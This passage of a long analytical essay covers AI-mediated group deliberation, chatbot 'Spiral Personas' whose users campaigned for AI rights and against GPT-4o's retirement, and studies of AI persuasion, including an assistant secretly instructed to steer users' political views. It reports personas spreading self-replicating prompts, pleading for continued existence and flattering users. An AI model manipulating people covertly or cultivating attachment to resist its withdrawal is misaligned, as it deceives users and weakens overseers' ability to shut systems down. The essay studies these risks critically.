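2. A language model drafts many candidate statements, perhaps 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election, and shows the group the leading candidates.
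5. The members rank these themselves, and then write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those.
7. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. In tests where the researchers removed parts of the system, most of its success came from the simulated election.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead. The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes. Groups became less divided after using the AI, but groups that talked without a mediator did not. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens'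 assembly of 200 people chosen to match the country's population.

The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the statements it wrote after the critiques gave the minority more than its share. The team found no link between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs, and participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This evidence is fairly reassuring for a group of five with an honest operator.

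### A statement that never reached the vote

Members can only rank the statements that the machine has written. Apart from blocking exact duplicates, the original system had no mechanism for making the candidates diverse. An invented case shows why this matters. Five people discuss a hand-off, and the model drafts three statements:

- A: AI systems should take over high-stakes decisions once they pass agreed tests.
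- B: Humans should keep these decisions permanently.
- C: The transfer should be gradual and reversible.

Ann and Bob rank three draft statements A, C, B. Cal and Dee rank them B, C, A, and Eve ranks them C, B, A. The Habermas Machine can count votes by the Schulze method, which picks any candidate that beats each of the others head to head. C beats A by three votes to two, with the support of Cal, Dee and Eve, and beats B by three to two, with the support of Ann, Bob and Eve. C therefore wins, and it looks like a sensible compromise.

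But C assumes there will be a transfer. Suppose the model had also drafted D: "There should be no transfer unless a later assembly votes for one." Eve likes D best, Cal and Dee put it just below B, and Ann and Bob put it between C and B. D beats each of the other three statements by three votes to two. With the same people and an honest count, the group would have recommended waiting for another vote, and they couldn't have learned this from the result for C.

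The critique stage offers some protection, since Eve could write that C assumes too much. But she would have to notice the assumption first, and the co-writing experiments suggest that people often don't notice a slant in text they have just used.

### Agreement as the goal

Some critics object to the aim of these tools. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's view of deliberation, because Habermas never held that people should deliberate in order to reach agreement. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who points out that the choices of training data, optimisation target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

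Another complaint is that members of the group never talk to one another. At an event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), the philosopher José Luis Martí asked whether the system gets people to reason together or only refines agreement that already exists. Tessler conceded that it is "minimally deliberative" and said there had been little movement on deeply entrenched issues. Succession may well be an entrenched issue for many people, in which case the machine might do little more than find wording that both sides can accept.

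However, a system's aim depends partly on its instructions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the same system could highlight where a group disagrees. A vague sentence that everyone can sign would be less useful to an assembly than a statement that members agree about testing AI systems but disagree about whether those systems could ever deserve authority. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours wider use of such tools and likewise argues that they should encourage constructive disagreement and avoid premature consensus.

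The reassuring result on minorities may not hold for larger groups and general-purpose models. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising public opinions. Its closest look at minorities used summaries of 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. People who thought most Americans disagreed with them got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. People whose opinions were statistically unusual also got lower scores, by 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of similar size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002.

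The gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings agree only moderately with human ratings. But the gaps consistently disadvantage people with unusual views. The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped, so a check designed to protect one would miss most of the other. These models summarised opinions directly, without a simulated election or critiques, which might explain why they represented minorities less well than the Habermas Machine did.

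The machine's developers suggest reaching 1,000 people by splitting them into 100 tables of ten, then merging the tables' statements ten at a time. Members could inspect each stage, which is an advantage over a single summary. But a view held by one person at every table, or 100 people in total, could disappear at the first stage, and the later stages could not recover it because they combine only the tables' statements.

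Rewording a minority's messages can backfire too. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. When an AI reworded the juniors' messages, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, partly because the group discounted the messages as AI-generated. The juniors felt less isolated when the AI put forward counterarguments of its own. Neither method changed the outcome much, and the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences in 80% of cases overall.

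*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that a faster mediator doesn't save participants any work, since they must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Delegating that work might be reasonable for planning rules. In a debate about succession, AI systems would be speaking for humans on whether AI systems should decide for humans, which would give them a small part of that authority before anyone had voted on it.

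### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Members would also have everyday chats with AI, to look up a term or get some background. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) measured how often models use persuasive techniques in such chats when not told to persuade. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations into opening questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. For comparison, they told the models to persuade in some of the conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, labelled the techniques in each reply.

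Without instructions to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common was logical appeal, in 69% of replies, but almost any answer that gives a reason would count as one. Framing, which means presenting information so as to favour one way of seeing it, appeared in 34% of the models' replies but only about 5% of highly rated human replies to the same posts. Poungpeth and colleagues measured techniques rather than changes in opinion, and an AI played the users, so the audit can't show that the replies persuaded anyone.

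To illustrate the effect of framing, suppose the best forecasts are that a hand-off would prevent 100,000 deaths a year and carry a 1% risk of permanent disaster. A member asks two assistants about it. One replies that keeping humans in charge would lose 100,000 lives a year, and that a hand-off has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster. The other replies that a hand-off would save 100,000 lives a year, but with a one-in-a-hundred chance of permanently ruining the future.

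Both replies accurately report the same two forecasts. The first uses a world run by AI as its baseline, so human control looks like a loss. The second uses the present world, so the lives saved look like a gain and the disaster looks like a loss. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so the first reply probably makes handing control to AI sound better. The assistants may not have intended this, since any description of a change needs a baseline.

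### Three ways to put the question

The wording of the question before an assembly also has a starting point, and whoever drafts it chooses that starting point for everyone. Each of these invented versions could pass for neutral:

| Question | Default | Burden of proof | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under what conditions should AI systems take over high-stakes decisions from humans? | A hand-off happens once someone meets the conditions | On people who think no conditions would be enough | Left out, unless a member proposes it as a condition |
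| Should AI systems take over high-stakes decisions from humans? | Humans stay in charge | On people who want a hand-off | Treats yes and no as equal, though a no is easier to revisit |
| Should humans keep the final say over high-stakes decisions that AI systems make better? | Human control lapses unless members renew it | On people who want humans in charge | Puts the power to reverse a hand-off itself to the vote |

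The first version shifts the debate the most without anyone making an argument. A member who opposes every hand-off can answer "none", but will probably feel pressure to propose strict conditions instead. The final report then lists everyone's conditions, and readers may take the list as agreement in principle to a hand-off. The third version assumes a disputed claim, that AI systems make these decisions better.

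A successionist could fairly complain that the second version treats human control as the default, so that only supporters of a hand-off have to justify their position. Waiting does harm too, especially if AI systems are already suffering under human control. The usual reply is that a society can reverse a decision against a hand-off more easily than a decision for one. That is a good reason to ask more of those who want a hand-off, but it is one side's argument, and the assembly should hear it as an argument rather than have it built into the question.

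The default matters even more when a motion needs more than a bare majority. Suppose 40 members of a 100-member assembly want a hand-off, 60 want humans to keep the final say, and any motion needs two-thirds to pass. Under the second version, the hand-off gets 40 votes and fails, so humans stay in charge. Under the third, human control gets 60 votes, seven short of the 67 it needs, so the hand-off goes ahead even though no member's view has changed.

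## Chatbot personas whose users campaigned for AI

In persuasion experiments, researchers choose what the AI argues for, and they have hardly ever had it argue for AI itself. The closest real case of AI changing minds about its own standing arose outside an experiment, in the spring of 2025, when some ChatGPT users started posting online on behalf of the characters they were chatting with.

A persona is a character that a language model keeps up through a conversation, often with its own name and manner. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez (2025) traced how these cases usually developed. In April a user would report having "awakened" a persona, almost always in ChatGPT and probably in GPT-4o. In May the user would introduce it on Reddit with a manifesto about its consciousness that the AI had mostly written. By June the users and their personas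 had projects. Some wrote "seeds", which are prompts that get another chatbot to produce a similar persona, or "spores", which store a particular persona so that a user can bring it back later or in another company's model. Others set up forums and websites. Still others campaigned for AI rights, with demands so similar that Lopez cited one "AI Bill of Rights" as typical. By July some accounts posted almost only AI-written text. Lopez called the characters Spiral Personas because the texts constantly referred to spirals.

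### What 115 cases can show

Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other sites. Lopez did this by hand over most of a month, to avoid any chance of an AI distorting the record. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and some tens of thousands.

A collection like this can show that something exists and roughly when it began. Lopez found almost no examples before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been out since the previous May, and then a jump at the start of April. The jump came too early to have been caused by the late-April update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering people. It also came slightly before the feature that users themselves often credited, which was released on 10 April and let ChatGPT draw on past chats. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March.

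Lopez's collection of cases can't show how common the pattern was. One commenter pointed out that most people never post anything. If that is also true of people with these personas, there could be more than a million such users. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so the estimates run from one user in 95,000 to one in 190. Lopez also wanted to explain why users post, but a collection made up only of people who posted can't show how often a persona gets its user to do so. The apparent uniformity of the personas may also result from how cases are found. Lopez calls certain alchemical symbols a good sign of these personas, and searching for those symbols will mostly turn up cases that contain them.

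The biggest gap in the evidence is that we mostly don't know what users and chatbots said to each other before the posting started. Lopez had only a few transcripts and interviewed nobody.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded the company's reversal as it happened. Within a day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and promised to bring the model back for paying users. It was available to them again by 12 August, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. In *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, Roytburg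 (2025) reports that Altman later conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch.

The reprieve lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. Newer models now offered that warmth, it said, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. (Altman had restored it only for paying users, so the share among people who could actually choose it was presumably higher.)

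The campaigners did not think fifteen days was enough. A petition passed 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Some people tried to build their own copies, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Software developers could still pay to connect to versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI is retiring those too, in January 2027 according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

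The campaign continued after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT. In October 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI published *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), which roughly translates as "Eight months after its removal, the effort to save GPT-4o is somehow still going." The story reports a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could run it themselves.

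### What the campaigners asked for

Only some of these people seem to have thought of GPT-4o as a someone. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% a practical dependence on it. One user had named a companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Posts that complained of losing a choice used the language of rights more often than other posts (27.7% against 14.9%), but mostly about users' rights as customers.

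*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 12% fell under "Rights and Welfare", a category that combines the rights of humans, users and AI. So if the coding is right, users demanded something on the AI's own behalf in at most about one in eight of these posts. The coding is a weak point because GPT-4o mini did it and Wu has not yet run the planned reliability checks on the demands.

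Public posts may also understate what people believed. In 13% of the posts that made demands, users objected to being called things like addicted or delusional, and people who expect such labels have a reason to write about customer service instead. Still, this looks mainly like a protest by customers, some of them grieving, that included a smaller movement for AI.

Lopez says GPT-4o itself "inspired" the August campaign, and worries that future models will know the tactic works. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's related concern that a model good at emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. This could happen even if the model never asked for help. Lai and Wu studied posts, not chats, so neither can say whether GPT-4o ever asked.

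### Parasites, altruists and role-players

Lopez compares the personas to parasites. A parasite depends on a host and harms it, but doesn't need intentions. On this reading, certain patterns of text became common because they got people to reproduce them. The seeds fit this reading well, since Lopez tried a few on GPT-5 and about half of them worked. It also fits well that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same things. There is less evidence of harm. Lopez says that most of the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs, but gives few details, partly to protect strangers from attention and partly because many cases were borderline.

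The commenter nostalgebraist thought the comparison left out the obvious explanation, that the users were acting on what they believed. Someone who thinks a suffering mind is asking for help will naturally post its manifestos. Nostalgebraist imagined a study of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that Christians think it is true. If the users were wrong about the personas, their campaigning was misguided altruism.

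Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thought the AI had also inflated their sense of their own importance. Lopez added that a host's good motives don't stop something from being a parasite. That seems right, and it makes the two readings compatible. Altruism explains why a person might post, while the parasite account explains why one kind of text spread and others didn't. The best evidence for altruism is Lopez's report that users most often stopped after the AI told "a lie too blatant", which is what one would expect if belief in the persona had been driving them.

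Users may instead have been steering a game. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun with a seed, so they had asked for the awakening that followed. Some personas opposed the spiral ideology, and Lopez thought these just mirrored their users. Another commenter noticed that the AI texts drew heavily on internet horror fiction.

Role-play is a better explanation for how the conversations started than for how they ended. One commenter deliberately set out to study personas, then spent April to late June hardly eating and convinced that the AI had a direct connection to their brain, a state they later said closely resembled mania. Lopez also thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced these personas for people who hadn't sought them out, though this is hard to confirm without transcripts.

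*Persona Parasitology*, a later post, examines what the parasite comparison predicts. It treats the underlying pattern of text, rather than the persona, as the parasite, so a persona could be gentle and sincere and still belong to a pattern that harms people as it spreads. Biologists expect a parasite that spreads through lasting close contact to be fairly mild, because it needs its host to keep functioning. A parasite that spreads through material left in the environment can be more harmful. By analogy, a persona in a long private relationship should do less harm than one that gets its user to post large amounts of text online for future models to learn from.

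The post predicts that distinct variants will appear within about a year, each suited to one way of spreading. AI-rights advocacy and pleas for continued existence should persist, while the spirals and symbols gradually change. If companies filter the material, versions that evade the filters should appear within months. Finding that everything still looked much the same in late 2026, or that single personas kept using several ways of spreading at once, would count against the comparison.

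Persistent advocacy is a weak test because altruism would also produce it. People who believe an AI is suffering will keep saying so, whatever imagery goes with it. Specialisation by route is a better test, but Lopez's cases gave it little early support, since users often combined seeds, websites and manifestos in one project. The deadline has arrived, but a fair check would require someone to repeat Lopez's count and record how each persona spread. Even then, the results would be hard to interpret, because the personas could have faded only because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model that produced most of them.

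The comparison matters for weighing an AI's testimony because, if a plea for help makes a text more likely to spread, we will see many pleas whether or not anything is suffering. Lopez often saw personas use the word "ache", apparently for the lack of continuity between chats, and thought a sentient system might say this. But Lopez hadn't established whether the personas arrived at the word independently or users had copied it from one another. Pleas could still be true even if they are common because they help texts spread. *Persona Parasitology* allows that a pattern might spread better by producing personas that actually suffer.

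### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The evidence so far doesn't show whether the chatbots changed people's beliefs or attracted people who already held them. Separating the two requires assigning chatbots to people at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, using a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, professed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and tried to make friends.

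They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK policy. At the end, people who had used the friendship-seeking versions rated AI 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious than people who had used the cold ones, and 4.9 points higher on actually being conscious, a measure that included feeling emotions, pleasure and pain. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single chat and answered the questions a month later. In that group, the gap on actually being conscious was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

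Belief in AI consciousness shifted by 4.9 points after a month, which is small compared with the 13 points by which AI persuaders shifted views on policy in a quarter of an hour. But those persuaders were instructed to persuade, while nobody had told this model to argue that AI is conscious. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. The study compared warm chatbots with cold ones and had no group without a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from cold chatbots lowering people's belief.

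The same experiment may help explain the GPT-4o campaign. At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet over the month, people's sadness at the end of conversations grew faster with the friendly versions than with the cold ones. Across all versions, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. An attachment like that could lead people to campaign for a model even if they had no view about its moral status.

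No published experiment appears to have measured whether talking with an AI changes people's views on AI rights or on human control of AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) measured views on the moral treatment of an AI and on banning advanced AI, but its participants read a description of a fictional assistant and never talked with one. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested changed moral judgments about human conduct. Researchers could easily fill the gap by taking the design they already use for British policy and substituting two statements: that it is wrong to delete an AI against its wishes, and that AI systems should make the most important decisions. They would need to report the results for each statement separately.

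### From sympathy to succession

In Christiano's terms, the first statement concerns whether an AI matters, and the second depends on whether its goals are good. Nearly everything the campaigners wanted concerns whether an AI matters. Under the October proposal, OpenAI would archive a finished model but wouldn't have to keep running it. OpenAI could agree to that, and to most protections against cruelty, without letting GPT-4o decide anything.

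A few of Lopez's personas went further and produced documents on why the present civilisation needs a successor, with protocols for bringing one about. Lopez called this a niche interest and the attempts "very silly". A serious case for succession would have to show that an AI's goals and judgement were good enough for it to govern, and its users' affection is poor evidence of either. OpenAI had to roll back one version of GPT-4o because it agreed with people too much, a trait that can comfort someone lonely but would be alarming in a government.

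Sympathy could still tilt a decision about a hand-off by influencing how AIs are counted. Lopez estimated that GPT-4o had about 15.8 billion separate chats between April and August 2025 (190 million daily users, 65% of them on GPT-4o, for 128 days). Lopez argued that even if each chat had only 0.01% of a person's moral weight, together they would have the weight of more than a million people. This argument deserves some thought as a reason to avoid casual cruelty. But if people also gave each chat a vote, GPT-4o would have outvoted humanity by about two to one. An assembly that agreed to protect AI systems would need to decide separately whether they count as voters and how many of them there are.

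Sympathy could also make a hand-off harder to undo, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on humans being able to switch the system off. In August 2025, a day of protest led OpenAI to promise the return of a model that did little more than converse with users. The company withdrew it for good six months later, so attachment delayed the decision but didn't prevent it. A system that ran hospitals and pensions would be harder to turn off even without such attachment, and more so if millions of voters believed that turning it off would kill a friend.

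## Why laboratory persuasion has been hard to find outside the laboratory

AI's persuasive advantage in experiments may be hard to see in real politics because most voters spend almost no time with a political persuader. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o, by contrast, had already spent a great deal of time with it. If AI persuasion mostly fails outside the laboratory, the asymmetry in a debate about succession could be much smaller than the experiments suggest.

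### Looking for AI in the 2026 midterms

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion two weeks after the American midterm elections and found almost none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

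The polling argument is weak. If an advertisement changed minds in September, October's polls would already reflect the change, and polls misjudge results for many other reasons. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The advertisements were also one-way messages, whereas AI's clearest advantage over human persuaders has been in conversation.

Text messaging is a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. According to Tadepalli, one campaign found that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If each long conversation shifted opinion by 13 points, as in the contest with champion debaters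 and canvassers, and no other voters moved, the average shift across everyone texted would be between 0.02 and 0.04 points.

Foreign influence operations have done badly too. OpenAI's first report on groups using ChatGPT for this purpose, in 2024, covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Those groups used 2024 models, so their failure is weaker evidence about current ones.

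### Getting people to listen

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks the hard part is getting someone's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the AI's messages costs almost nothing, but on these figures a campaign would persuade at most about twice as many voters for the same money.

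A widely repeated figure makes the attention problem look even worse. Yale researchers ran Facebook advertisements offering people a dollar to talk about politics with an AI. They showed the advertisements to 8,000 people, and 73 exchanged at least two rounds of messages. The figure comes from *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?*, a news feature in Science from August 2026. The details come from 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese digest of the feature whose title roughly means "AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you".

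The digest's claim that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to talk goes too far. The 73 excludes anyone who stopped after one message, and many of the 8,000 probably scrolled past without considering the offer. Only around one viewer in a hundred clicks on an ordinary Facebook advertisement, so the figure doesn't show any special dislike of AI or politics. It is also third-hand, from a digest of a news story about a study. It does suggest that advertising is a poor way to start political conversations.

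People who use chatbots don't often bring up elections. Anthropic found that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and politics, policy or social issues more broadly in about 5.75%. *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote* (Novak, 2026) reports that 8% of Americans said they were using AI to learn about the midterms, a small share but many millions of people.

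A simple formula shows why attention matters so much:

average shift in a population = share of people who take part × average shift among them

In the expert contest, AI shifted opinion about 1.6 times as much as champion debaters did, but the share of people who take part can vary a hundredfold. A debater who shifts everyone in a room by 8 points has a far larger total effect than an AI that shifts 1% of them by 13 points, which averages only 0.13 points across the room.

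### Eight weeks of hints

An assistant that people already use might avoid the attention problem by working its arguments into ordinary conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built assistant, then eight more weeks in one of three randomly assigned groups. In one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used the assistant without those instructions, but one of them ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

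Eight weeks of hints shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote, the hints shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Many people never received the hints. After five weeks, UBI had come up for only a third of the group with the persuasive assistant, so the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics for everyone. Even then, 40% of that group finished without any mention of UBI.

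Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, though. Velez and colleagues estimated that the hints shifted people who actually received at least one by 0.068 standard deviations. So the tenfold difference breaks down roughly like this:

- People who never received a hint account for a factor of two (0.068 ÷ 0.034).
- The greater effect of an open conversation on those who had one accounts for a factor of about five (0.36 ÷ 0.068).

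A typical hint contained 54 words about universal basic income (UBI), compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings for hints received more than twice as many as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Persuasion seems to require someone's sustained attention, which a brief mention doesn't provide.

A company could tell its assistant to push harder, but users might leave. People with the persuasive assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they didn't detectably use it less during the experiment. The study might understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and didn't train it to persuade, and because participants knew they were in a study that might show them persuasive material.

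### Voters who did listen

The best reply to the sceptics is that AI can move people even during a real election campaign, provided they agree to talk to it. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with about 6,500 people, covering the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics that year, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preferences from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging three to five rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a randomly assigned side.

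| Contest | Approximate shift (points) |
|---|---|
| American presidential election | 2.9 |
| Canadian election | 10 |
| Polish election | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure | 10 to 14 |

Smithsonian Magazine compares these results with professionally made video advertisements, which typically shift views on policy by about 4.5 points. It quotes the psychologist Sacha Altay, who thought the effects were closer to those of experts talking to people one on one. His comparison is fair for persuasiveness per person reached, but a campaign can show a video to millions of people who would never agree to a conversation.

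The AI again relied mainly on facts. When the researchers stopped it from using facts and evidence, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), worry that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' information. In a debate about succession, a model might similarly have better material for one side because more people have written in favour of that side, but this is an inference.

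The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to real politics, according to Nature Asia. Some people would presumably end a conversation like that as soon as they realised what it was for.

### Rival messages, trust and time

Even people who listen to one persuader usually hear from others. If a voter talks with an AI for one candidate and then with an equally persuasive AI for the other, the two effects may largely cancel. Two very persuasive campaigns could therefore leave the polls almost unchanged, though either could win easily if the other lost access to its model. So the lack of a visible swing doesn't prove that AI persuasion is weak. Cancellation is a less convincing explanation for the midterms, however, with so much of the advertising on one side.

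Trust also takes time to build. People tend to hear political arguments from friends, parties and newspapers whose record they know, while a campaign's chatbot is new to them. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. In the UBI experiment, hints shifted people who already trusted the assistant by 0.060 standard deviations and others by 0.021, but chance could easily explain the difference. If trust does matter, AI could eventually become more persuasive, because people may come to trust an assistant that has given them good advice for ten years.

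Finally, the effects fade. In the American election experiment, about 34% of the shift, or about one point out of 2.9, remained after roughly 41 days. In the expert contest, most of AI's effect had disappeared within ten months. A campaign that persuades someone in the spring may therefore have to get their attention again before they vote.

Defenders of the laboratory results can argue that effective AI persuasion is hidden or too new to measure. The Reddit experiment ran for months before the forum's moderators learned of it, and similar accounts could be working elsewhere. Velez and colleagues answer that a commercial chatbot's slant has to appear in what it writes, so outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions. Such checks wouldn't find people posting AI-written arguments under false names. The argument that AI persuasion is too new to measure seems stronger,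 since campaigns were still experimenting with AI texting in October 2026, and weak results from early attempts would be little evidence of how well later ones will work.

Other researchers think the fears will prove exaggerated. According to 虎嗅网, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan points out that earlier communication technologies caused similar alarm, much of it unjustified. The sociologist Robb Willer suspects that persuasion is already closer to its maximum effectiveness than its minimum, because people have studied it for thousands of years.

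Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, defines persuasion broadly to include capturing attention, building relationships, deceiving people and inventing new ideologies, as well as winning arguments. Linch's best guess is that current AI systems are better at persuasion in this sense than the median human but worse than the median professional doing their own job. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to be having in the world.

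That judgement mixes how persuasive AI is with how much it has been used to persuade. If few organisations have seriously tried to persuade people with AI, its impact will be small however persuasive it is. The broad definition still seems right for anyone trying to build a successionist movement from nothing, who would need to attract and keep followers. An advocate addressing people who have already agreed to listen could manage with a much narrower set of skills.

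### Which setting a succession debate would resemble

A convened assembly would recreate most of the laboratory's conditions. Its members would have agreed to take part, probably for pay, and would expect to spend days on the arguments. This would remove the main barrier that AI persuaders face in ordinary politics. That conclusion is an inference, because no experiment has tested AI persuasion about succession in an assembly.

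The UBI experiment measured persuasion in both settings. Suppose its results carried over exactly to a 100-member assembly in which 40 members favour a hand-off before hearing from any AI. Eight weeks of hints from members' everyday assistants would raise that number to about 41, whereas one open conversation with each member would raise it to about 61.

Members would know that they were hearing an advocate, but that might not protect them much. Participants in the UBI experiment easily recognised that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, and it still had ten times the effect of the hints. Members might also argue back less than they would against a human, as people did in Tomaino's experiments. But his main experiments used topics such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may argue back harder when humanity's future is at stake.

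The other barriers to persuasion could remain in an assembly. Members would hear rival advocates and come to trust one another, and they could wait before voting. How much this helped would depend on the organisers and on whether both sides had equally good AI.

It is also unclear how firmly members would hold their opinions. Many American voters knew Trump and Harris so well that they had probably chosen between them long before the experiment, which may be why the AI shifted their views much less than it shifted opinions about psychedelics. Most people have thought far less about a hand-off than about a presidential election, so AI might shift their opinions on it more. But those opinions may rest on religion or loyalty to their children, which could be harder to shift than an opinion about a candidate.

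A long reflection could resemble either setting. If people spent years in organised deliberation, AI advocates would repeatedly have willing listeners. If it were a public debate spread over decades, most people would hear only fragments of it while doing other things, as they do in ordinary politics, and no single conversation would matter much. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of hints built up from week to week, though eight weeks is very short compared with decades.

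A deliberate hand-off would also require such a public debate to end in a decision. A legislature or an assembly would probably make that decision after listening closely to advocates for both sides. Decades of ordinary politics could therefore end with a small group hearing arguments in conditions close to those of a laboratory, just before an irreversible vote.

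## The proposal to hand decisions to AI, and what losing an argument proves

If AI advocates won over most of an assembly just before a vote on handing decisions to AI, they might have manipulated its members, but they might also have been right. Someone who keeps losing arguments to a better-informed colleague should usually reconsider. Some supporters of a hand-off expect humanity to be in that position with AI soon.

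*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) makes a detailed case for this view. Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

### Virtue, intellect and speed

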